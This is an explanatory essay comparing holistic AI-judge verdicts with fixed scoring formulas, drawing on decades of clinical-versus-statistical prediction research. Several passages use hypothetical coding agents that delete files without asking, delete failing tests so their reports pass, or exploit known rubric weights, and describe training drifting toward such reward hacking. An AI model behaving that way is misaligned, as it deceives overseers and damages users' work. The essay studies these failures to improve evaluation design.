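# Overall verdicts or fixed formulas: how AI judges should combine what they observe

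## Two ways to turn a judge's reading into a decision

An AI judge is a language model that reads the work of another AI system and reports on it. Developers use AI judges because having people read everything that modern systems produce would be too slow and expensive. A judge's reading can be turned into a decision, such as a grade or a pass, in two ways. The judge can give one overall verdict, or it can answer a set of narrow questions and leave the decision to a formula fixed in advance, such as a weighted sum with a pass mark. Psychologists have studied the same choice for most of a century with human judges, including psychiatrists, counsellors and admissions committees, and their results make up much of the evidence.

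### What model judges do

The most familiar job for an AI judge is grading answers. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, describes judges that score one answer at a time, pick the better of two, or work through a checklist.

Reviewing an agent's work is harder. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and its end product can look fine even when something went badly wrong along the way. So the judge may also read the log of actions, and sometimes runs tools of its own. Yu reports a comparison on 55 programming tasks in which a judge with that kind of access disagreed with the majority verdict of human reviewers 0.3% of the time, while a judge that saw only the final output disagreed 31% of the time. Much of that gap presumably comes from what each judge could look at rather than from how it weighed what it found.

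Judges also supply the reward when a model is trained by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score (the reward), and an update makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a script can often compute the score by checking the result against a known answer or running tests. No script can do that for medical advice, so a judge has to. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged them. A judge's mistake matters more in training than in an ordinary test because it changes the model as well as its score.

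### Observing and combining

Judging has two steps. In observing, the judge establishes particular facts about the case: the tests ran, the answer names the right drug, the tone is rude. In combining, those facts turn into one decision. The psychologist Jack Sawyer, reviewing prediction studies in 1966, distinguished the two steps, and either of them can go by judgment or by rule. With a coding agent as the case, the four possibilities look like this:

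| | Combining by judgment | Combining by rule |
|---|---|---|
| Observing by judgment | A judge reads the agent's log and decides whether to accept the work | A judge answers five questions about the log, and a weighted sum decides |
| Observing by rule | A script counts failed tests and deleted files, and a judge decides whether to accept the work | The script's counts go into a formula, which decides |

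A check is one narrow question for the judge, answered yes or no or on a short scale, and a cue is the recorded answer. The table's left-hand column produces a holistic verdict, in which the judge decides how much everything counts. The right-hand column is mechanical aggregation, in which the rule for combining the cues was fixed before anyone saw the case. The outcome is the fact the judgment is meant to predict or match, such as whether the agent's code later broke something.

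A formula can use subjective judgments as long as somebody records them as numbers. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, stress that the two methods differ only in how they combine information, so an interviewer's subjective rating can go into a formula next to a test score. Their everyday example is the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for heart rate, respiration, reflex, muscle tone and colour.

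*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a stranger example, in which a fixed formula combined highly impressionistic observations. In 1941 a researcher named Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were close to plain fact, like the duration of the psychosis, and others were as interpretive as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Wittman set the weights by judgment, based on the importance that earlier studies gave each item, and then combined the items arithmetically.

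Meijer and colleagues count a verdict as holistic if somebody did the weighing in their head, even if the verdict comes with good written reasons. The same goes for a language model that writes pages of reasoning before its grade, because however good the reasoning is, no rule fixed in advance ties it to the grade.

The distinction matters if judges are better at one step than the other. Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that human experts are much better at choosing and coding the relevant information than at combining it. Language models may not share this pattern, but if they do, their natural place is the top right cell of the table, where the judge supplies the cues and a rule combines them.

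### From free verdicts to fitted formulas

Most designs in use start from a rubric, a written list of checks, with or without weights. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, while an atomic one breaks quality down into yes-or-no statements. A rubric specifies what to look at, but designs that use the same rubric can differ greatly in how much of the combining they leave to the judge.

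The least structured option is a free verdict, in which the judge has no rubric. In one of the baselines that Gunjal and colleagues trained against, the judge saw a prompt and an answer and gave a rating from 1 to 10. In a rubric-guided holistic verdict, the judge also sees a list of checks, with labels such as "essential" or "optional", but still gives a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. The labels guide the judge, but it doesn't have to follow them.

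A judge can also answer each check and then choose how much each answer should count in this particular case. The result is calculated from the answers and weights, so the design resembles a formula. But it belongs in the left-hand column because the judge sets the weights after seeing the case. Unlike a single rating, this design at least records the weights, though the judge may have picked them to fit a conclusion it had already reached.

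With fixed weights that freedom disappears. The usual formula, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the work satisfies check $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that check. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so that tasks with long rubrics and tasks with short ones are comparable. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI research agents on practical questions from life and work, uses the same formula, with weights that human annotators set separately for each task. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model label every check and then turned the labels into numbers by hand: 1.0 for essential checks, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid.

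The weights in a formula are a matter of opinion, and they can change how candidates rank. Meijer and colleagues give an example of five imaginary job candidates with scores on an ability test, a conscientiousness scale, a biographical questionnaire and an interview. With equal weights, candidate 4 beats candidate 2 by 13.5 to 13. If the ability test and the interview count double, candidate 2 wins by 20.5 to 19.5. The best of the five candidates is the same either way, and Meijer and colleagues say that equal and unequal weights tend to give very similar results in practice.

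Instead of setting the weights by opinion, a designer can learn them from past cases with known outcomes. Dawes calls a linear model proper if its weights are the ones that best predict the outcome, and improper if they come from anywhere else, such as intuition, equal weighting, or a statistical imitation of an expert's own verdicts. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) gives LLM-Rubric, a 2024 method for AI judges, as an example of learned aggregation. In LLM-Rubric, a language model answers the checks, and a trained component predicts a rating from the answers.

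Meijer and colleagues describe two designs that combine overall judgment with a formula. In mechanical synthesis, the judge's overall impression becomes one more cue in the formula, with its own fixed weight. In holistic synthesis, the formula produces a result, which the judge may then change. They expect decision makers to like holistic synthesis, but they also expect it to reduce accuracy somewhat.

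Separate checks do not guarantee separate observations, either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tries sending one check per request and sending the whole rubric at once with a separate answer for each check. Its main runs send one check per request because of halo effects, the tendency of an overall impression to influence answers to particular questions. Psychologists described this tendency in human raters as early as 1920. In a severe case, a judge that has a good overall impression of a report answers every check in the report's favour, so the formula counts the same overall verdict several times.

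### One report, five checks

Suppose a coding agent has finished a job and handed in a report, and a judge answers five checks about it:

| Check | Weight | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the report open with a short summary? | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Does it list the files that the agent changed? | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Does it show that the tests pass? | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Does it state what remains unfinished? | 2 | Yes | 2 |
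| Does it show that the agent asked before deleting files? | 3 | No | 0 |

The report earns 7 points out of 10, so its weighted sum is 0.70 and it passes with a cut-off of 0.70. It also passes under a rule that allows at most one failure. It fails under an all-must-pass rule, which accepts a case only if it satisfies every check.

All three formulas use the same cues but differ on compensation, that is, whether success on some checks can make up for failure on another. The weighted sum allows passing tests and tidy paperwork to make up for an unauthorised deletion. It would give the same 0.70 to an agent that asked permission but failed its tests, and to one whose only faults were omitting the summary and not mentioning unfinished work. "At most one failure" also allows compensation but ignores the weights, so it would reject a report that lacked only the summary and the file list, even though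 that report scores 0.80 on the weighted sum.

A holistic judge could improve on this. It might notice that the deleted files were temporary ones the agent had created a minute earlier, in which case the failure hardly matters. Or it might notice that the agent had deleted the failing tests. The deletion recorded under the fifth question would then make the third answer worthless, and 0.70 would be far too high. A weighted sum can't account for that kind of interaction unless somebody foresaw it and wrote a check for it.

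The same freedom can hide how the judge reached its verdict. If it returns a bare "pass", nobody can tell whether it found the deletion harmless, overlooked it, or let a well-written summary outweigh it. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) calls one version of this problem "silent value completion". A rubric that lists criteria without a rule for conflicts between them may leave the winner open. In the paper's example, answer A beats answer B by 0.70 to 0.30 under one weighting and loses by the same margin under another, and every weighting in between is consistent with the rubric. A judge that still declares a winner has added its own value judgment. Its verdict may still agree with a human's, so a high agreement rate doesn't rule this out.

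*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* proposes making evaluators declare the trade-off between criteria. Without any weights, one answer clearly wins only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A declared trade-off settles more pairs, but when humans scored the criteria, its verdicts on those extra pairs disagreed with the target verdict 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the pairs that the strict rule settles.

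Formulas have a weakness too, because they don't show how their weights were chosen. Anyone can check the sum, but there may be no record of why the deletion check has a weight of 3. With a weight of 4, the report would have scored 7 out of 11, about 0.64, and failed.

### Four standards of comparison

Accuracy is how well the decisions match the outcome, but often no outcome is available. Dawes gives the example of admitting graduate students for their eventual "professional self-actualization", which nobody could measure until at least twenty years after they had finished. Overseers of AI systems frequently use human labels instead, and accuracy then means agreement with the people who wrote the labels.

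A decision is transparent if an outsider can tell which considerations decided it and what would have changed the result. The five-check table meets this standard for how it combines the answers, but it does not show why the judge answered "yes" to the third check.

Openness to gaming is how much a party can improve its result without improving its work if it knows or can guess what the decision is based on. Robustness to optimization is how well a score keeps tracking quality as training raises the score. Over-optimization occurs when training raises the score while quality falls.

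These last two are easy to confuse because both give poor work high scores. Gaming requires an agent that has a goal and knows something about the rule. An agent that knows the five weights and the cut-off can work out that it will still pass with one three-point failure, but no more, and can skip the request for permission whenever waiting is inconvenient. If the weights are secret, it has to guess which failures would still let it pass.

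Training can have the same effect without such knowledge or any intent. Suppose the weighted sum is the reward, and attempts that stop to ask permission tend to run out of time, so they end with failing tests and no summary and score 0.60. Attempts that delete without asking finish the job and score 0.70. Each update makes the second kind more common, and after enough rounds the model deletes without asking, even if it never thought about the rubric in any attempt. Something like this already happens with reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Gunjal and colleagues note that these models tend to rely on surface features like length and formatting, and a model in training can drift towards those features because they score well. Keeping the formula secret doesn't prevent this, because the model is trained on the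 scores the formula produces.

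## Human experts compared with formulas

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before language models needed grading, almost always on accuracy. In a typical study, an expert and a formula predict the same outcome for the same people. The researchers then wait for the outcome, or look it up in old records, and check which predictions were closer.

Dawes ran one of these comparisons on admissions to his own department, psychology at the University of Oregon. In the spring of 1969, teachers there rated 111 graduate students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, from 1 for those who had dropped out in academic difficulty to 5 for outstanding students. Dawes tried to predict these ratings from three facts about each student: standardised admissions test score, undergraduate grade average, and the selectivity of their undergraduate college. He set the weights by regression,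 which finds the weights that best fit known outcomes. Such weights usually predict the cases used to fit them better than they predict new ones, so he tested them on students he hadn't used for the fitting, a method called cross-validation.

The formula's predictions had a correlation of .38 with the later ratings, while the admissions committee's average ratings had a correlation of .19. (A correlation is 0 when two sets of numbers have no linear relation and 1 when they line up perfectly.) When Dawes put the three facts on a common scale and weighted them equally instead of using the fitted weights, the correlation rose to .48.

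This result is shaky because the committee's figure comes from only 23 students, and a correlation from so few people is very imprecise. The sample was that small because the committee kept changing its rating scale slightly. The committee had also rejected the applicants it thought weak, which narrows the range of its ratings among those who remained and tends to lower the correlation. Dawes considered the example typical in that the formula did better than the people and neither did well. He complained that psychologists often took the formula's low correlation as evidence that formulas are a poor method, but blamed the experts' even lower correlation only on the choice of experts.

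### The tally since 1954

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the best-known early count in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. ("Clinical" in this literature means holistic, whether or not the judge works in a clinic.) *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods* (Pederson, 1974) summarises his findings. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one of 16 to 20 studies. By 1957 Meehl had 27 studies and counted no wins for the experts. In 1965, with about 50 studies, he announced one clear win for the experts, which Lewis Goldberg disputed within three years. Grove and Meehl later reported that the 1954 exception also needed correcting.

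In 1989 Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote in *Science* that there had been nearly 100 comparisons, and that the formula had equalled or beaten the experts in virtually every one. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) lists ten areas where formulas did better, starting with parole in Pennsylvania. Interviewers' ratings of long-term prisoners' prospects correlated about .06 with what happened after release, while a formula using three facts from the record reached .22. As in Oregon, the formula did better, but neither method predicted well.

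The largest count is a 2000 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by William Grove and colleagues, which covered 136 comparisons in medicine, psychology and other fields. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl put the experts' share of wins in 136 studies at "not more than 5 percent", slightly below the lowest figure in the published analysis.

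Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar gap in a 2006 meta-analysis aimed at counselling psychologists. In their strictest selection of studies, which provided 48 separate estimates, using formulas improved accuracy by 13%. The gain varied with the kind of prediction, the setting, the type of formula, and how much information the expert and the formula each had.

In about half of Grove's 136 studies, experts and formulas did not differ substantially in accuracy, so the popular claim that formulas beat experts is a bit too strong. Even when the two are equally accurate, a formula can be the better choice because it costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Replacing an expert with a formula will probably bring a modest gain in accuracy or none, with a small risk of a loss.

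### Hiring and admissions

In 2013 Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and a formula predicted the same outcome for employees or students. They tried to match the information on both sides. Where they couldn't, they allowed the experts to know more than the formula but not the reverse. They also left out formulas whose designers had chosen the cues after seeing which ones predicted the outcome. The average correlations were:

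| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic success | .47 | .46 |

The experts here knew the jobs and the organisations well. For job performance, Kuncel and colleagues describe the gap as an improvement of more than 50%. This figure comes from the ratio of .44 to .28 and does not mean 50% more good hires. They also report that if an employer hires 30% of applicants, letting experts do the combining loses about a quarter of the benefit the selection procedure could have brought.

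Many of the formulas had fitted weights, and fitting makes a formula look more accurate than it is, so Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this. Under their strictest correction, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts didn't do better on either.

The individual comparisons are more informative than the averages. Before those corrections, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 comparisons. The exception is a 1964 study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings reached .74 and the formula .54. The widest gap in the formula's favor was .78 for a regression on six kinds of cue against .35 for the assessors. It deserves little weight because the sample was 35 people, few enough for a regression to fit a good deal of noise. One of the smaller gaps, .45 to .37, is not a direct comparison, because the formula's figure comes from one meta-analysis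 and the experts' from another.

In eight of the 25 comparisons, the formula was a plain sum or average that counted every cue equally, with no fitting. It did better in all eight, by .07 to .17. This is weaker evidence than eight independent confirmations, because two pairs of comparisons each come from a single study and three comparisons use unpublished data that other researchers passed on. Still, these eight bear most directly on AI judges, because the people who write rubrics usually choose the weights themselves and have no outcomes to fit them to.

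### Who observes and who combines

All of these figures concern the combining step. Sawyer's 1966 review also asked where the observations had come from. It covers 45 studies by Pederson's count and 40 by Grove and Meehl's. Pederson reproduces a table of the results, which records how often each arrangement predicted significantly better or worse than whatever the researchers had compared it with:

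| Source of the observations | Combined by | Comparisons | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 8 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Expert | Formula | 12 | 8% | 76% | 16% |
| Tests and records | Expert | 12 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Tests and records | Formula | 32 | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| Both | Expert | 24 | 0% | 63% | 37% |
| Both | Formula | 10 | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Methods in which an expert combined the observations never did significantly better than the methods they were compared with. The most successful method used a formula to combine the experts' observations with test results, which suggests that the experts had noticed useful things that the tests missed.

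The second row is less encouraging. In it, experts rate the case and a formula combines their ratings, which is very close to having an AI judge answer a checklist. Of 12 comparisons, this method won about one and lost about two. These numbers are too small to rank it below any other method, and each row's method was compared with different alternatives. But most of the formulas' strong results in Sawyer's review come from cases where they used test scores and records, and a checklist for an AI judge often includes neither.

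### Pathologists and Hodgkin's disease

Hillel Einhorn directly tested the arrangement in that second row in a study of cancer biopsies published in 1972. His study is the closest precedent for the checklist-based AI judge. Expert pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. For each biopsy, they coded a set of features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All of the patients eventually died, so Einhorn could compare both the coded features and the overall ratings with how long each patient had survived.

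According to Dawes, the correlations between the doctors' overall ratings and survival time were all virtually zero, and some went in the wrong direction. But when Einhorn put the features the doctors had coded into a regression, they did predict survival. The doctors had recorded relevant information that their overall ratings didn't reflect.

All the information in the formula came from the doctors who gave the overall ratings, so it used nothing they didn't know. The doctors coded the features before giving those ratings, so going through a list first wasn't enough to make the ratings any good.

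The comparison favored the formula, though. The doctors rated severity, while the regression was fitted to patients' actual survival times. A pathologist may reasonably call a disease severe for reasons that have little to do with how long the patient will live, so part of the formula's advantage could come from predicting survival directly. An AI judge can easily be at the same disadvantage if its developer asks it to rate "overall quality" but cares mainly about whether the code will break next month.

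Einhorn's formula needed known outcomes, but researchers can also build a formula from an expert's past verdicts alone. They use regression to find the weights that best reproduce those verdicts, then let the formula judge new cases in the expert's place. Psychologists call this bootstrapping, and the formula usually judges better than the expert it imitates. Dawes describes a 1971 study in which psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of other graduate students from ten measures of background, aptitude and personality. Every judge was less accurate than the formula built from their own predictions. Goldberg found the same for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists who used a personality test to distinguish neurosis from psychosis. The usual explanation is that the formula keeps the expert's average policy and removes weight drift, the changes in emphasis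 from one case to the next.

Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers got 74% right on average, the formulas built to imitate them got 72%, and 77% of the officers did better than their own imitation. Several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled them and reanalysed the same answers, 72% of the imitations did better than the officers. So a formula can lose to an expert simply because its cues were in a bad form, and an early result in favour of either may change when the cues are recoded more carefully.

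Another option is to show the expert the formula's answer and let the expert make the final decision, which Meijer and colleagues call holistic synthesis. The 1989 *Science* article describes a test of this on the diagnosis of progressive brain dysfunction. A formula identified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians got 58% right from the same data and 75% after seeing the formula's answer. Inexperienced clinicians improved from 63% to 68%. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the formula's answer.

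### An intuitive rating that held its own

An interview used by the Israeli army provides more favourable evidence for overall judgment. In the mid-1950s the army asked Daniel Kahneman, then a young officer with a psychology degree, to redesign the interview it used to assess recruits for combat units. He describes this in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Under the old procedure, an interviewer talked with the recruit for 15 or 20 minutes, formed a general impression, and predicted how well the recruit would do. Later checks found these predictions almost worthless.

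Kahneman had read Meehl's book. He chose six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each one. The interviewers had to score each trait from 1 to 5 before moving on to the next, and a formula would then combine the scores. The interviewers hated this, and one complained that he was turning them into robots. As a concession, Kahneman had them close their eyes after scoring the six traits, imagine the recruit as a soldier, and give one more score from 1 to 5.

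Some months later, the army received commanding officers' evaluations of several hundred of these recruits. The sum of the six scores predicted the evaluations much better than the old impressions had, though still far from perfectly. To Kahneman's surprise, the closed-eyes score, which recorded the interviewer's overall impression, did just as well as the sum. He then set a formula that included this score as one more cue, with the same weight as the six traits together.

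The improvement over the old interview can't show that formulas are better, because Kahneman changed the questions, the scoring and the combining all at once. Comparing the sum with the closed-eyes score is more informative, because both came from the same interviews, and they did equally well. It isn't obvious why an overall rating worked for the interviewers but failed for Einhorn's pathologists. One plausible reason is that the interviewers were predicting roughly what the officers later reported, an overall impression of a soldier, whereas the pathologists rated severity and the outcome was survival time.

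*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, a 2019 paper by Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, develops the idea into a procedure for business decisions called the mediating assessments protocol. A board considering whether to buy another company, for example, first agrees on a short list of questions that should settle the matter. People then assess each question on the evidence, without letting the answer to one influence the others. The board discusses the deal as a whole and decides only after it has all the assessments in front of it.

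The delay is meant to protect the separate assessments from halo effects, but the final decision is still a holistic verdict. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony base their case largely on what psychologists have learned from job interviews, so their protocol is a recommendation rather than another comparison of experts with formulas. It suggests an easy experiment with AI judges. A developer could ask for one overall rating after the judge has answered every check, then test whether adding that rating to the formula improves its predictions.

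### Objections to the comparisons

Robert Holt, a psychologist who defended clinical judgment, thought the comparisons between experts and formulas were unfair. According to Pederson's summary of his 1970 article, the statistician can practise on a first group of people, comparing their scores with the outcomes and adjusting the weights, before being tested on a second group. The expert usually gets no such practice. Holt wanted the expert to have the same chance, by helping to choose the outcome and the measures, making predictions for a first group, studying the hits and misses, and then trying again.

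John Campbell and colleagues replied in 1970 that an expert who did all this would essentially be using the statistical method. That is a fair point about definitions, but it doesn't really answer Holt, who could say that experts with decent feedback might catch up. The equal-weight formulas in the data that Kuncel and colleagues assembled are a better reply. These formulas use no feedback from a practice round, yet they beat the experts in all eight comparisons.

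Holt also objected to particular studies in Sawyer's review. Some of the formulas had no cross-validation, some outcome measures were poor or contaminated by the predictions, and some of the "clinicians" hardly qualified as clinicians. The samples were often too small to detect a difference, which may be why Sawyer's table contains so many ties. Dawes replied in 1979 that a search of the literature had found no study in which experts beat a formula when both worked from the same codable information. Holt had also suggested that clinical judgment may be more about understanding people than predicting what they will do. Dawes countered that understanding somebody should give you at least some ability to predict their behavior.

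That challenge is limited to "codable information", which takes away the experts' advantage of often seeing things that nobody has turned into a number. However, Kuncel and colleagues note that in many of the real studies the experts knew more about the applicants than the formula included, and they still did worse. Experts might still do better in the rare case with a decisive fact that no designer foresaw, such as a broken leg in somebody who the formula predicts will go to the cinema, because a difference in average correlation reveals very little about such cases.

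In *When Clinical Description Becomes Statistical Prediction* (2004), Drew Westen and Joel Weinberger offered a different defense of clinicians. They argued that the debate had confused whether clinicians are good observers with whether they are good at combining what they observe. If clinicians describe a patient using a fixed set of statements, and a statistician combines them, the descriptions can be reliable and can predict a good deal. Meehl's side has little reason to object, since this agrees with the most successful row in Sawyer's table.

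Some studies of managers that Pederson reviews also support Westen and Weinberger. In a 1969 study, psychological tests, practical exercises and ratings of personal characteristics each had a correlation of about .4 with managers' later increases in responsibility. A formula combining all three reached .62, while the assessors' overall judgment was .25 lower. Nobody had cross-validated the formula, so the true gap is probably smaller. Observers added less in a 1958 study of supervisors, where using interviews and practical exercises alongside two ability tests raised the correlation from .27 to .33 at most. In a 1971 study of nearly 6,000 people at the Bell telephone companies, the formula did only slightly better than the assessors, with a correlation of .463 compared with .44.

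Abraham Korman's 1968 review of 40 attempts to predict how managers would perform is a more direct challenge. He found no reason to prefer statistical methods, and thought that judgments from formal executive assessments and peer ratings looked more useful than the other methods. But Korman mostly compared different kinds of evidence. If peer ratings predict better than a personality questionnaire, this shows that peers are good observers, but not whether an expert or a formula should combine their ratings.

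Pederson compared how well four of Sawyer's methods worked for managers, using the same candidates at an assessment centre run by the Canadian public service. Their exercises included an interview, a group task and handling a manager's paperwork. Pederson tested how well each method predicted supervisors' ratings of communication, self-motivation, tolerance for stress, human relations and decision making. After cross-validation, he concluded that there was no evidence of a difference between the methods.

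This result supports the experts less than it first appears to, because only three of the study's cross-validated correlations differed significantly from zero. The supervisors had given their ratings after just six months, each from their own point of view, and on different scales from those used at the assessment centre. When the outcome is this hard to predict, every method predicts poorly, and a better way of combining can't be told apart from a worse one. Pederson himself warned against generalising from the result.

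Weak outcomes cause a second problem that more data would not solve. Faculty ratings, supervisors' ratings and commanding officers' evaluations are all overall impressions, so a formula that predicts them well may reflect what impresses a supervisor. AI developers have the same problem when they check an AI judge against human labels. The pathologists' study is stronger than most of the literature on this point because it measured how long patients lived, which doesn't depend on anyone's impression.

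### From job applicants to AI agents

The reason experts do worse than formulas may not apply to language models. Experts may do worse because they get tired, change their emphasis, or dwell on whatever is most striking, and a model judge could have more or fewer of these faults than a person. We can't learn which from a study of admissions committees, but we can use the same experimental design. One judge supplies both the cues and the overall verdict, and researchers compare each with an outcome that the judge had no part in producing. Developers can repeat Einhorn's study with a language model in a few days.

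The results are harder to apply to a judge whose scores train another model. A biopsy doesn't change because a hospital has started using a formula. Job applicants do prepare for interviews, but these studies measured accuracy in ordinary use, without having applicants return thousands of times and adjust a little after each score. The studies therefore don't show whether a formula or an overall verdict stays more accurate when the model being judged adapts in this way.

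Kuncel and colleagues address the objection from defenders of expert judgment that experts, unlike equations, can adapt when circumstances change. They reply that jobs have been quite stable over time, and that a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy even if the ideal weights shift. Its accuracy suffers seriously only if a cue reverses direction, so that a good sign becomes a bad one, which they say nobody has ever observed in hiring.

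Training can produce that reversal. Suppose a formula gives three points when a coding agent's report shows that the tests pass. Among honest reports, a "yes" on this check indicates better work. But if the agent starts deleting failing tests and the reward makes this more common, then after enough training a "yes" may come mostly from agents that deleted tests. The same formula will then favour the worse work.

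## Why a formula can beat the judge who supplies its inputs

The formula that predicted survival in Einhorn's study used only what the pathologists had written down. Bootstrapping is more surprising because even the weights come from the judge, yet the formula usually predicts better than the judge does. An equation from the 1960s shows where this gain comes from and how much a judge must know beyond the recorded cues to beat the formula.

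### The lens model

People can't perceive the size or distance of an object directly, so they infer it from fallible cues such as the image on the retina. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who studied perception, drew these cues as a lens between the object and the person's judgment of it. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the lens idea to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgment in 1955. He had ten psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between their estimates and the patients' results on a standard IQ test was .47.

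The model has two sides. One describes how the cues relate to the outcome, and the other describes how the judge uses them. To measure both, a researcher needs a batch of cases with recorded cues, an overall verdict from the judge and a known outcome. The researcher then fits two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the outcome and the other predicting the judge's verdict. Ledyard Tucker's 1964 equation, which Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used to compare judges with their imitations, connects the two:

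$$r = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r$ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between verdicts and outcomes.
- $R_e$ is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts them. (The $e$ stands for environment.)
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts those verdicts. (The $s$ stands for subject.)
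- $G$ is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge's typical weighting resembles the one that works.
- $C$ is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers: the part of the outcome that the first sum fails to predict, and the part of the verdict that the second sum fails to predict.

Each regression splits its target into a predicted part and a leftover, and the leftovers are uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues. So a verdict can match the outcome only if the predicted parts agree, which gives the first term, or the leftovers agree, which gives the second.

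The linear model of the judge is the weighted sum that best reproduces the judge's verdicts. It follows its weights perfectly, with nothing left over, so its accuracy is $G R_e$.

Suppose a judge weights the cues well ($G = 0.9$), the cues predict the outcome fairly well ($R_e = 0.7$), and the judge follows its own typical weighting only loosely ($R_s = 0.75$). If $C$ is 0, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.47. The model of the judge has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, even though it uses no outcome data. The whole gain comes from removing the part of the judge's verdicts that its typical weighting doesn't explain, which here is pure noise.

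If the leftovers contain real knowledge, discarding them lowers accuracy. The two square roots multiply to about 0.47, so each 0.1 of $C$ adds nearly 0.05 to the judge's accuracy. The judge matches its model when $C$ reaches about 0.33, and matches the best possible weighted sum of the cues, which scores 0.70, at about 0.48. From that point, no choice of weights can make the formula beat the judge, because what the judge knows isn't in the cues, or isn't there in a form that a sum can use.

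The crossing point depends heavily on $R_s$. If $R_s$ rises from 0.75 to 0.95 and everything else stays the same, the judge needs a $C$ of only about 0.14 to match the formula. A judge that rarely strays from its own weighting loses little accuracy by straying, so a small amount of extra knowledge is enough to offset the loss.

$R_s$ is often called consistency, which is a bit misleading. It falls when a judge gives different answers to the same case, but also when a judge reliably uses a fact that nobody recorded, or combines the cues in some way other than adding. Goldberg reported that for many kinds of clinical judgment, a regression could predict a judge's verdicts about as well as the judge's own reliability allowed, which means that what the regression missed was mostly noise.

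### Modelling the judge

In Goldberg's study of neurosis and psychosis, 29 clinical psychologists each judged 861 patients. Modelling the psychologists produced a small average gain, from .28 to .31. In a stricter test, Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and compared it with the psychologist on the rest. The model was still more accurate 72% of the time.

With the averages from this study, the equation gives a crossing point at a $C$ of about .13, above which the judge would beat the formula. The psychologists' average $C$ was .08, so they had some valid knowledge that the linear models missed, but not enough to beat the formula.

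Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. This composite judge reached .35, while its model reached only .33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, raising $R_s$ from .77 to .89. It had left $C$ at .13, which was now above the crossing point of about .09. Modelling helps by removing noise, so it can do harm when something else has already removed it. Goldberg thought pooling judges might generally be the more powerful technique, but it took a lot of work, since every psychologist had to read every case.

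Many later studies measured the same quantities. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected them for 259 tasks from 78 papers:

| | All tasks | Tasks with expert judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy ($r$) | .55 | .49 |
| Match in weighting ($G$) | .81 | .68 |
| Predictability of the outcome ($R_e$) | .79 | .74 |
| Predictability of the judge ($R_s$) | .80 | .83 |
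| Match in leftovers ($C$) | .05 | .17 |
| Accuracy of the judge's model ($GR_e$) | .64 | .51 |

These are working-paper figures, and the published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ slightly.

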